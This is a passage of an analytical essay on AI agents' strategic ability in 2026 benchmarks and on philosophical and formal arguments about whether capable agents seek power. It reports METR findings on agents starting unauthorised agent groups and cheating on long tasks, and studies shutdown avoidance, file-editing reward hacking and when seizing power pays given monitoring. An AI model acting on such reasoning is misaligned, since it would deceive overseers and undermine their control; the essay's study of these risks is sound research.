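up to a maximum of 1, and an unsolved level scores 0. A system that needs twice as many actions as people do gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean either that a system fails most levels or that it solves them very slowly. A system that solved every level with about 14 times as many actions as people would score only 0.5%.

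The best score in March 2026 was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In one test with a specially built harness, the software around a model, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on an environment that was already known and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently made the model good at one game without making it better at working out new ones.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. A model that solved every level equally efficiently would get that score by using about 26% more actions than people need. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing a model's memory.

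The games researcher Julian Togelius and his colleagues claimed that language models almost always fail at games they have not seen. The ARC-AGI-3 results from March fit this claim, but those from September do not. The claim may still hold for other kinds of games, because ARC-AGI-3's games share a format that developers had six months to prepare their models for, even without access to the hidden games. These games require a model to work out unknown rules, as any unfamiliar setting does, but they include no rival that changes its plans in response to the model's moves.

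### Weeks of engineering and weaker strategy

Most strategic work lacks the clear end and known score of a game. The broadest assessment of such work in 2026 comes from METR, which got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress is easy to verify. They were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or modelling adversaries.

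MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, gives agents work that is easy to check. The agent must rebuild a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. It can compare what its version does with what the program should do, and fix the differences. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes one task that Claude Opus 4.7 completed in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI think the same task would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. The benchmark's hardest tasks were still unsolved at the time.

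METR based its judgment of the agents' weaknesses on more varied evidence, including six benchmarks, information from the companies about how they use agents, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. This breadth makes the finding more relevant to strategy than a result from any single benchmark, but it leaves no one number to check. Some of the apparent successes on long tasks came from cheating, so the engineering results may be somewhat too favourable.

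In the same assessment, METR examined what agents could do against people trying to stop them. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents without permission. They could not have hidden a large group from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had prioritized shutting it down. This is close to a direct test of strategic competence, because a company would look for the agents and respond to what it found. METR expected such operations to become substantially more robust within months. Its report covers March to June 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

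### Why cheap verification might matter

An agent that can check its work can afford to make mistakes. Suppose a project has ten steps, and the agent gets each one right 70% of the time. If it can't detect errors, it completes the whole project correctly with probability

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

If it can test each step and try up to five times, the probability becomes

$$(1-0.3^5)^{10} \approx 0.98$$

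The numbers are invented, and real attempts are less independent than in this example, since an agent that misunderstands a step will probably misunderstand it again. But the example illustrates how the same level of skill could produce excellent software, where an agent can retry failed steps, and poor strategy for a company entering a foreign market, where it can't.

Easy verification also helps during training. In reinforcement learning, a computer can reward a program that passes thousands of tests, but nobody can quickly grade a five-year business plan, so developers train models much more on tasks that can be graded automatically. Other proposed explanations are that agents do best on tasks similar to their training and that they struggle when a task needs a new idea. These explanations overlap considerably, because the tasks that are easiest to check are often also common in training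 and solvable with known methods.

A test of these explanations on METR's own software tasks found little evidence for them. GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 features, such as whether an agent could easily check its score and whether the task required new ideas. Four leading models' performance on each task was then compared with what METR's model predicted from the time the task takes people. If easy verification were the main reason for the gap, the models should have done better than predicted on tasks with that feature.

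The effects were small, and one of the three that had looked most promising beforehand was the opposite of what was expected. Only one feature, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, reached significance, and it did so barely and on just one of the measures.

This is weak evidence against the explanations, because all the tasks came from a narrow range. METR's set consists mostly of software tasks that a computer can grade, so it contains nothing like a trade negotiation. Chess researchers had a similar problem when they looked for a link between intelligence and skill only among strong players. Errors in GPT-5.4's ratings, or in the estimates of how long people take, could also have hidden a real effect. The gap METR describes between engineering and strategy may well be real, but its cause is uncertain.

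### Does strategy reward intelligence less?

According to a 2022 argument, AI systems would gain much less from their intelligence in long-term strategy than in engineering. It starts by contrasting software developers and architects, whose products others can judge on their merits soon after they are finished, with the leaders of companies and countries, whose strategies nobody can judge with confidence until years later.

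People can use AI for engineering and advice while keeping long-term planning for themselves. The relevant contest is therefore between AI systems that plan for the long term and people who have AI engineers and advisers. In the argument's example, one firm has a human chief executive and AI staff, and the other is run entirely by AI. Both have superb engineering, so the AI firm wins only if its chief executive is a better strategist.

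The argument gives two reasons to doubt that it would be much better. The first is that economies and politics may be chaotic, so that small errors in what a planner knows grow quickly. If an error of size ε doubles every three months, and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts

$$T = 3\log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right) \text{ months}$$

Halving the initial error extends the forecast by only three months. Beyond the forecast's range, a brilliant planner predicts no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb.

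The second reason is that the leaders of companies and countries don't come from the top 0.1% in intelligence, although we would expect them to if intelligence were the key to the job.

That second reason is weaker than it looks. Leaders also need luck, charm and connections, and selecting people for those qualities lowers their average intelligence even if intelligence helps at every level. Given the correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership in the studies of people, the most successful 0.1% of leaders, if chosen on leadership alone, would average only about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, an IQ of roughly 114. That average is compatible with a real benefit from intelligence, and it is not evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

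Critics also question whether chaos limits strategy so severely. A planner may not need to predict prices three years ahead if it can accumulate money, skills and technology that are useful however things turn out. Defenders of the argument reply that what stays predictable over the long run tends to follow fairly simple patterns, which a person with good tools could also find. That seems plausible for economic growth but less so for a contest with a particular rival, where a small advantage in each month's decisions could add up.

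Another reply is that AI may have no advantage in long plans but could avoid them. A system far better than people at software could rely on short plans that use that strength, such as breaking into computer networks. The firm with the human chief executive would also need AI advisers that do what it wants, and people already have trouble getting AI systems to do what they want.

The evidence from 2026 fits the argument's division of work, because agents do best on tasks where others can judge the result quickly, and METR found them weaker at strategic judgment. The narrow spread of ratings in bargaining also fits the idea that skill brings smaller rewards in some fields. But the argument was about a lasting limit, and these results would look the same if developers had not yet found a good way to train models for strategy. The rapid progress in *Slay the Spire* and ARC-AGI-3 is a reason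 to be cautious about treating the weakness as permanent.

The reply about short plans has become stronger since 2022. METR lists finding security vulnerabilities among the tasks where agents now do work that would take an expert days or weeks, so the technical advantage that the reply depends on now partly exists. But METR also found that companies could still detect and shut down a large unauthorised operation, which suggests that technical skill did not make up for weak strategy in the first half of 2026. Comparing the two imagined firms over several years would test the original argument much better, but the models would be out of date by the time the comparison finished.

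## Whether capable agents seek power by default

METR examined whether agents could keep an unauthorised operation running inside a company. Whether capable agents would want to run one is a separate matter, and the best-known argument about it, instrumental convergence, is older than today's language models. It comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, both restate the argument before testing it. In numbered steps, it goes roughly like this:

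1. Intelligence and final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, can vary independently. An agent could be as intelligent as you like and want only to make paperclips or calculate digits of π.
2. For a wide range of final goals and situations, survival and resources would make an agent more likely to get what it wants.
3. Intelligent agents tend to pursue whatever makes them more likely to get what they want.
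4. So intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival and resources, whatever their final goals.

According to the first premise, known as the orthogonality thesis, an agent's skill does not reveal whether it is ambitious. According to the second, an agent may still seek power as a means to some other goal. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and turns the whole planet into computing equipment to help with the proof. Such a machine would seek power only to complete its task.

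Bostrom's list of useful means also includes better technology, improved thinking and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Neither he nor Omohundro said much about power itself, but Tarsney points out that many, if not all, of the items are forms of power.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it leaves open which ones developers will produce. Gallow raises two doubts before setting them aside. Software that directs air traffic may not need to want anything, and a system trained for a task may be much more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. Both possibilities are compatible with the thesis, but either would weaken the argument considerably.

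### A fork with four end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting over time, which consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, a reward for each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives later rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward after discounting.

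A small example shows the main idea. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, where it will stay for good. The right path leads to a room with doors to three other end states. The agent collects the reward of its end state at every later step, so if it is patient enough, only the end state matters. We don't know what the agent wants, so suppose the four rewards come independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to be the largest, and three of the four are on the right:

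$$P(\text{right is best}) = \frac{3}{3+1} = \frac{3}{4}$$

If the end state on the left is being switched off, three quarters of randomly chosen goals give the agent a reason to avoid it, even though none of those goals is about survival.

The theorem doesn't depend on random draws. The rewards 5, 3, 2 and 1, for example, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the 5 on the right. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for cases where one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another. Whatever the starting rewards, at least as many reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

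"At least as numerous" is a weak guarantee, and later work strengthened it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that in one toy environment, avoiding the shutdown state is best under at least three quarters of the reassignments. It also suggests that in Pac-Man, dying immediately would be best under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

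Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging over possible reward functions R:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the starting state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as the agent becomes more patient. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the end state on the left has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the room on the right has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

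Agents do not necessarily prefer more power. Turner and colleagues constructed an example in which one path keeps three end states within reach and the other keeps only two of those three. The first path has more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour for an agent that wants either of the two shared end states.

### What the theorem assumes

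The theorem applies to an agent that follows an optimal policy in a world with a finite number of states and always knows which state it is in. The most widely applicable version also requires the agent to maximize only its average reward over the long run. A completely short-sighted agent at the fork would compare the rewards of the two possible next states, so it would be as likely to go left as right.

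Turner and colleagues warn that trained policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove a superintelligent AI would seek power, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over to real systems. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. But to predict what a particular system will do, we would still need to know which goals training tends to produce.

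The theorem does not address this because it counts every reassignment of rewards equally, and developers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but it is a claim about engineering, and the theorem provides no evidence for it.

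"Power" also has a wider meaning here than taking access or resources a task doesn't require. Turner and colleagues mention a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Most reward functions give the robot a reason not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it leaves fewer options. They count this as seeking power, although most owners would want the robot to avoid the vase. An agent that copies an administrator's password also keeps its options open, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

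### Gallow's random desires

Gallow thinks the argument goes wrong in moving from its second premise, about what would be useful to have, to its third, about what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but he isn't going to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources on the way. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* says that the usefulness claim itself needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, for example by making it more probable.

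To see what a superintelligent agent would pursue, Gallow imagines one called Sia and assumes as little as possible about her desires. Gallow gives each way the world could turn out a number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are random and independent, and each is equally likely to fall above or below a shared average by any given amount. If Sia faces a single decision with no later choices, she is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options.

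This is consistent with the figure of 3/4 from the fork, because the whole advantage of the right path there came from being able to choose later. Suppose a lottery, instead of the agent, picks which of the three doors on the right will open. The right path is now worth the average of three rewards instead of the largest. With random desires, that average is as likely to be below the reward on the left as above it, so the agent goes right only half the time.

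Gallow does find three biases that hold even with random desires:

- **Leaving less to chance.** An option that could lead to many different worlds tends to have a middling value, and a middling option is seldom the best of several. In one illustration with three options, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, and the most predictable is the most likely.
- **Keeping more choices for later.** This is the effect in the fork.
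- **Keeping her present desires.** Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b, and a change of desires now would make her choose a. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever she prefers. If all the numbers come from the same distribution, keeping them is better two times in three.

The third bias is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents have no general tendency to preserve their goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to serve a goal it still has. In Gallow's calculation, Sia judges a change in her desires by the desires she has beforehand, so the disagreement is partly about whether rationality requires her to do that.

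An agent that tends to choose options leading to more choices won't necessarily try to stay alive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia, an agent with random desires, can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Sia will probably play because playing leads to more possible choices, and this looks irrational only because we assume she wants to live.

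Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default result of creating a superintelligence. A bias toward an outcome can still leave it very unlikely. For example, someone who has to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney defends a version of the claim that Gallow doubts. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He considers an agent with random goals that maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its goals favour no outcome in advance and could be anything except indifference between all outcomes. He proves what such an agent does when option A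 gives more power than option B in one of four senses.

| How A's range of lotteries compares with B's | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A includes everything in B, and more | More likely to choose A, but not certain |
| A extends beyond B in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| A includes a relabelled copy of B, and more | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| A extends beyond a relabelled copy of B in every direction | More likely to choose A, but not certain |

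Relabelling means swapping outcomes, as with the rewards at the fork. The four senses cover several items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can still bring about roughly the same outcome as its destruction by doing nothing, so survival doesn't narrow the range of outcomes it can reach. Free information never narrows that range either, since an agent that has learned something can still act as if it hadn't. Money and computing power let an agent reach many more kinds of outcomes.

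Gallow anticipates a result like this and calls it uninteresting. Gallow argues that if power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, it is obviously useful, just as free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results also apply to risk, because an agent that prefers a more powerful position will accept some chance of a bad outcome to reach it. This goes further than taking power when doing so requires no sacrifice.

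The deeper disagreement between Tarsney and Gallow is about what counts as the same outcome. Tarsney allows two routes to the same outcome, such as an agent dying or surviving and doing nothing. Gallow thinks realistic outcomes should include the route, because an agent may care about it. Different options then never share an outcome, so only the relabelled comparisons in the table can apply. Neither view makes it certain that an agent will choose power. Tarsney's view seems more accurate for a system trained purely on results, such as whether a program passes its tests, while Gallow's seems more accurate for one whose training also penalises bad ways of getting those results.

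Even on Tarsney's own terms, most real options are not nested so neatly, because each lacks something the other offers. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what a random agent will do. For example, with four possible outcomes, one option might let the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. Another might let it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

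| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the other agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which option offers the more attractive kind of power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

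The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive for nearly any goal, so we could predict that many agents would seek it unless they expected excellent results without it or the attempt would require great sacrifices. In a world of many competing powers, like the present one, even the strongest agent can't hope for anything close to that. Seeking power in such a world is dangerous and rules out other attractive things, such as a quiet private life, so Tarsney thinks we may be able to predict little from the argument.

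Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power in itself. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so the two roughly cancel. But this reasoning doesn't apply when a developer has trained a model to stay within its permissions, because the training is some evidence about the model's preferences. Tarsney acknowledges that the goals of real systems may be far from random.

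### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, looks at how much the argument has to prove if it is to support fears of a catastrophe. He separates three claims, each stronger than the last:

1. Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
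3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power needn't want to wipe out all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people.

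Fears of catastrophe therefore depend on the further premise that AI systems will care far too little about what happens to people. People usually support this premise with cases where training went wrong. In one, designers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad objects that these were simple systems with crude goals, and that a modern language model understands what people mean. He told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

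That exchange is weak evidence because it shows only what the model says about an absurd plan. Being able to understand a moral reason doesn't establish a propensity to act on it under pressure. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that no known training failure comes close to the indifference to people that the argument depends on.

He makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. The first is that it mainly supports the claim that agents would resist being shut down. That resistance matters a great deal if an agent is already doing something terrible, but it doesn't show that the agent would do something terrible in the first place. An agent whose goal is to help people or save whales would also have a reason to stay switched on.

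Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which he replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the left path at the fork leads to 97 such end states and the right path still leads to three, random rewards now favour the left path 97% of the time. This implies either that we can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or that a sensible agent would treat all 97 states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer. But if the number of states doesn't matter in Dreamland, it is hard to see why it should matter that shutdown is only one state.

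A defender of the theorem could count only outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about. That would deal with Dreamland, but it requires knowing roughly what the agent cares about, and the theorem was supposed to work without that information.

The third objection is that we can't predict how an agent will behave from shuffled rewards. Thorstad gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1, and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the numbers produces the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. An AI system trained on reasonable data might be equally unlikely to end up with the shuffled values.

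The best answer is that it is enough if training could plausibly produce some goals that favour taking power, even if it couldn't produce every shuffle. The agent with the keys shows that training can produce goals nobody chose. Thorstad's main example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which needs only some misaligned systems to seek power over people. Thorstad's strongest claim is about a wide range of agents, so disproving it wouldn't rule out the few that Carlsmith is worried about. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

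This answer makes the argument easier to defend but weakens its conclusion from "capable agents seek power by default" to "some capable agents might seek power, and developers could have trouble finding out in advance." How worried to be then depends on facts about training and testing that nobody can deduce from the definition of a rational agent.

### What greater ability changes

According to the orthogonality thesis, ability doesn't give an agent new final goals. It can still change how the agent pursues the goals it has, because it changes which options are available and how risky they are.

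Turner and colleagues give an example of the first effect. An agent chooses between a left path, which leads to two end states that are easy to find, and a right path, which leads to three. Reaching two of the three on the right requires finding, for each, a single action among an astronomical number of others. If rewards are random and independent, an agent that hasn't found those two does better on the left two times in three, because it knows of two end states there and only one on the right. An agent that knows about all five does better on the right three times in five. Greater ability can therefore change which path gives an agent more power, and the agent may start to seek a kind of power it previously had no use for.

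Risk probably matters more. Suppose an agent can expect utility $u_0$ if it stays within its permissions, $u_1$ if it takes extra power and succeeds, and $u_f$ if it tries and fails. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure p is small enough:

$$p < \frac{u_1 - u_0}{u_1 - u_f}$$

Suppose an agent values behaving well at 0.6, seizing power at 0.9, and trying but failing at 0. It then has a reason to try only if its chance of failure is below 1/3. Greater ability that cut this chance from a half to a tenth would give it a reason to try, even if its goals stayed the same. In this case greater ability makes power-seeking both more likely and more effective, so good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence about a stronger one with the same goals.

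Greater ability can also weaken the incentive to seek power, because a more capable agent may get most of what it wants without taking anything. If that raises $u_0$ from 0.6 to 0.85, the limit drops to about 6%. For example, if an agent wants a proof and can find it on the computers it already has, it gains little from acquiring more computers.

Gallow is sceptical of the common claim that power costs less for more intelligent agents. He argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say that costs fall with intelligence without assuming something about what the agent wants. This is right about some costs. Suppose an agent dislikes taking power without permission enough to lower $u_1$ by 0.3. In the first example, it would then gain nothing from the attempt, even if it were skilled enough to be certain of success. But the argument doesn't apply to the chance of failure,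 which depends on facts such as how good the company's monitoring is.

Thorstad thinks ability also makes a system's goals safer, because a system that has learned from many situations is less likely to apply a simple goal where it doesn't fit. That could well be true when the risk is that the system misunderstands what its developers want. Ability helps less if the system understands what they want but has learned to care about something else.

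A benchmark score is relevant to whether an agent will seek power only if it measures an ability that would help the agent gain power. Skill at programming might lower an agent's chance of getting caught while breaking into a server, but a chess engine can only make chess moves, so its skill doesn't help it gain power. Even a programming score doesn't measure how much the agent would gain from the server or how much it minds breaking in.

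## Whether skill in a bounded task brings goals beyond it

A chess engine can't use its skill to take over a server, but on the board it does collect something very like power. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed a formula for judging chess positions, and many early programs used something similar. Without its terms for the king and for weak pawns, it is

$$e = 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P + 0.1\,\Delta M$$

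Each Δ is the engine's count minus the opponent's. The letters stand for queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns and legal moves (M, for mobility). An engine that is a knight ahead and has ten more legal moves than its opponent scores 3 + 1 = 4, the equivalent of four extra pawns. An engine that follows the formula therefore tends to gain material and restrict the opponent's moves.

For a chess engine, material and mobility are only means to winning. If its search finds that giving up the queen forces checkmate, the engine gives up the queen. In giveaway chess, where captures are compulsory and the first player to lose every piece wins, a queen is often a liability. Still, material helps with most aims a chess player could have, much as instrumental convergence predicts.

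A resource can be useful to a system that has no tendency to seek it. A faster processor would help Stockfish win, but Stockfish doesn't try to get one, or anything else outside the game. It can only choose chess moves, and its encoding of a position doesn't represent the computer it runs on. If someone starts to unplug the computer while Stockfish is winning, it keeps calculating its next move.

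### Four conditions for wider power-seeking

Stockfish's limits suggest four conditions that a system has to meet before its task can give it a reason to seek power in the wider world:

1. It can take actions that reach the world outside the task.
2. It has a model of that world, good enough to predict what those actions would do.
3. Its objective is one that states of the world can advance.
4. It looks far enough ahead for power to pay off.

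A system that fails one of these could still take access it doesn't need, perhaps by copying a habit from its training data, but not as a means to its objective.

| Condition | Stockfish | Language model playing chess with access to a computer | Agent running a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that reach the world | No, only chess moves | Yes, it can run commands and edit files | Yes, it can send messages and spend money |
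| Model of the world | No, only of chess | Yes, learned from text | Yes |
| Objective that the world can advance | No, only the position counts | Depends on what it takes winning to mean | Yes, profit depends on customers, rivals and rules |
| Long enough horizon | No further than the end of the game | Usually one game | Months or years |

For the language model, only the third condition is uncertain. If its objective is to win by legal moves, changing the file that stores the position would not achieve it. If its objective is to make the program record a win, changing the file may be the best option available. Models with these two objectives could get the same score in a match where neither can access the file.

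The horizon a system needs depends on what it might take. Editing a file brings a benefit within a minute. Suppose the business agent could spend ten hours obtaining an administrator's account that would then save it half an hour a day. It would take 20 days to recover those ten hours, so the account would be useful to an agent with a five-year assignment but not to one with a one-week assignment.

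Skill at the task is not one of the four conditions, but a harder task may require a system to meet them. Running a business, for example, requires sending messages and knowing what a supplier is. An agent that meets all four conditions may still stay within its permissions if it would gain too little by exceeding them or if respecting them is part of its objective.

### LeCun and Zador on the wish to dominate

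In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain status and have offspring. But intelligence is only a means to a goal, and the goal of survival comes from natural selection, which built it into even the simplest animals. Because AI systems never went through natural selection, LeCun and Zador expect the systems' intelligence to serve whatever goals people set.

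LeCun and Zador's best evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. The sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain the fighting, and LeCun and Zador point to testosterone. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Steven Pinker similarly blames the fear of a robot uprising on a muddled idea of intelligence that owes too much to Nietzsche's will to power.

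The animal examples show that a clever creature can lack a drive to dominate, but they don't show which kind of mind developers will build. LeCun and Zador also discuss power as something an animal wants for its own sake, but power could still be useful to a machine without that desire.

### Russell's coffee robot

In a public discussion of the article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, but it has a button that would disable that person first. Pressing the button makes the coffee more likely to arrive, so the best policy includes pressing it, even though the robot has no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

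Let q be the chance that the person switches the robot off, V the value of everything it would then fail to deliver, and d a penalty that the designers attach to disabling people. The robot does better by pressing the button if

$$qV > d$$

In Russell's example the penalty d is zero, so even a tiny chance of interference gives the robot a reason to avoid being switched off. If one coffee is worth 1 and the chance of interference is 1%, qV is 0.01, and a penalty of 0.05 would deter the robot. But if its job is 10,000 deliveries and switching it off would end them all, qV is 100 and the same penalty would not deter it. So a fixed goal alone can give the robot a reason to avoid being switched off, and a bigger job makes that reason stronger.

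LeCun answered that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is true for a single cup but not for a job with no end. He also said that people would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that they could add new terms to the objective when unforeseen problems appeared. He thus accepts Russell's logic, and the remaining dispute is about engineering, where the difficulty is choosing safeguards that still work when the stakes are much larger.

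Zador asked why disabling the person should be the best solution. It is best because Russell designed his example to meet all four conditions. The robot has a working button, it knows what the button does, its reward depends on staying switched on, and the errand lasts long enough for someone to interfere. The example therefore refutes the idea that only evolved drives can lead to power-seeking, but it doesn't show that a system will meet the conditions just because it is skilled.

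### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that many useful systems could be built so that they never meet all four. In his model, "comprehensive AI services", many systems each perform particular tasks, including developing new services. Together they could eventually do everything people expect of a superintelligent agent. Agents would be one kind of product among others, and progress would not depend on them.

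Translation is Drexler's example of a service that could be both safe and superintelligent. A translation system benefits from broad knowledge of the world, for instance to tell whether "bank" means a lender or the side of a river. But its objective is to translate the given text well, and gaining control over the people mentioned in the text would not improve the translation. The system therefore meets the second condition but not the third. Drexler holds that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task, and that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task.

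Drexler argues that high-level planning and design work divides into smaller tasks that need no agent. A business could use one service to forecast demand, another to compare suppliers and a third to draft contracts, while a person makes the decisions. None of these systems would have the company's five-year profit as its goal. He also thinks competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

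That last claim is doubtful, because an owner who wants more money would have an obvious use for a system that earns it with hardly any supervision. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, called the ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Drexler warns that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour need more study.

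Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his model fitted reality quite well, although language models were far from anything he had anticipated. Language models make it easier to move from one service to another, since the same model can translate a letter or run a business. Whether a model is a bounded service therefore depends largely on what people ask it to do and what they connect it to.

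### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo took up the question again in September 2021 in a long written conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI. They began with mathematics. Ngo thought an AI system could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the real world. Running a company seemed to him to require much more, including long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods.

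Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what a skill requires tend to imagine it as more separate from other skills than it is. A system trained to drive red cars very well will also have the basic ability to drive blue ones. Humans likewise prove theorems with mental abilities that evolved for chipping stone axes and dealing with other people. He conceded that theorem-proving would probably lead to dangerous abilities more slowly than most tasks, and that a superhuman prover without broader agency might be much easier to build.

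The cars illustrate a claim about capability; someone who can drive a red car may never want to drive a blue one. Yudkowsky also made a point about goals when Ngo imagined a planner that only solves hypothetical problems and leaves people to carry out its plans. Yudkowsky allowed that this might be somewhat safer, but argued that someone could give it the real situation as its "hypothetical" one, and that a plan powerful enough to change the world would be dangerous whoever carried it out. He attributed the danger to "the work you're trying to do".

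Ngo asked what separates a human-level chess player from a system that could colonise galaxies. Yudkowsky said there was no very simple answer, but that part of it was generality, which comes from being able to learn new domains. Beavers build dams with specialised abilities and don't build anything very different, while humans have flown into space even though evolution never selected them for space travel. He thought a system might be able to do advanced engineering with similarly specialised abilities, but not by default.

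They also disagreed about time horizons. Ngo suggested that a scientific agent trained only on experiments lasting hours or days would forget what it was doing if it ran for a month. Yudkowsky brought up Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens and then worked on passages of about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by this tenfold increase, but a hundredfold increase would have surprised him a little. For an agent trained on one-day tasks, those increases would mean working for ten days and for more than three months. But handling a longer text is easier than pursuing a goal for longer, so the example is only suggestive.

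Later that month, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo used chess as evidence for his side. People had once considered chess the peak of human reasoning, yet an algorithm that is essentially useless for real-world tasks had mastered it. He thought Go, StarCraft, Dota and protein folding followed the same pattern, and he expected it to continue until AI systems were superhuman at theorem-proving, programming and many office jobs. Programming contests have since partly fitted the pattern, because the systems that win them have not tried to take over the world. But the winners include general models that have broad knowledge of the world and can use a computer, which makes those models much less like Stockfish than Ngo's examples were.

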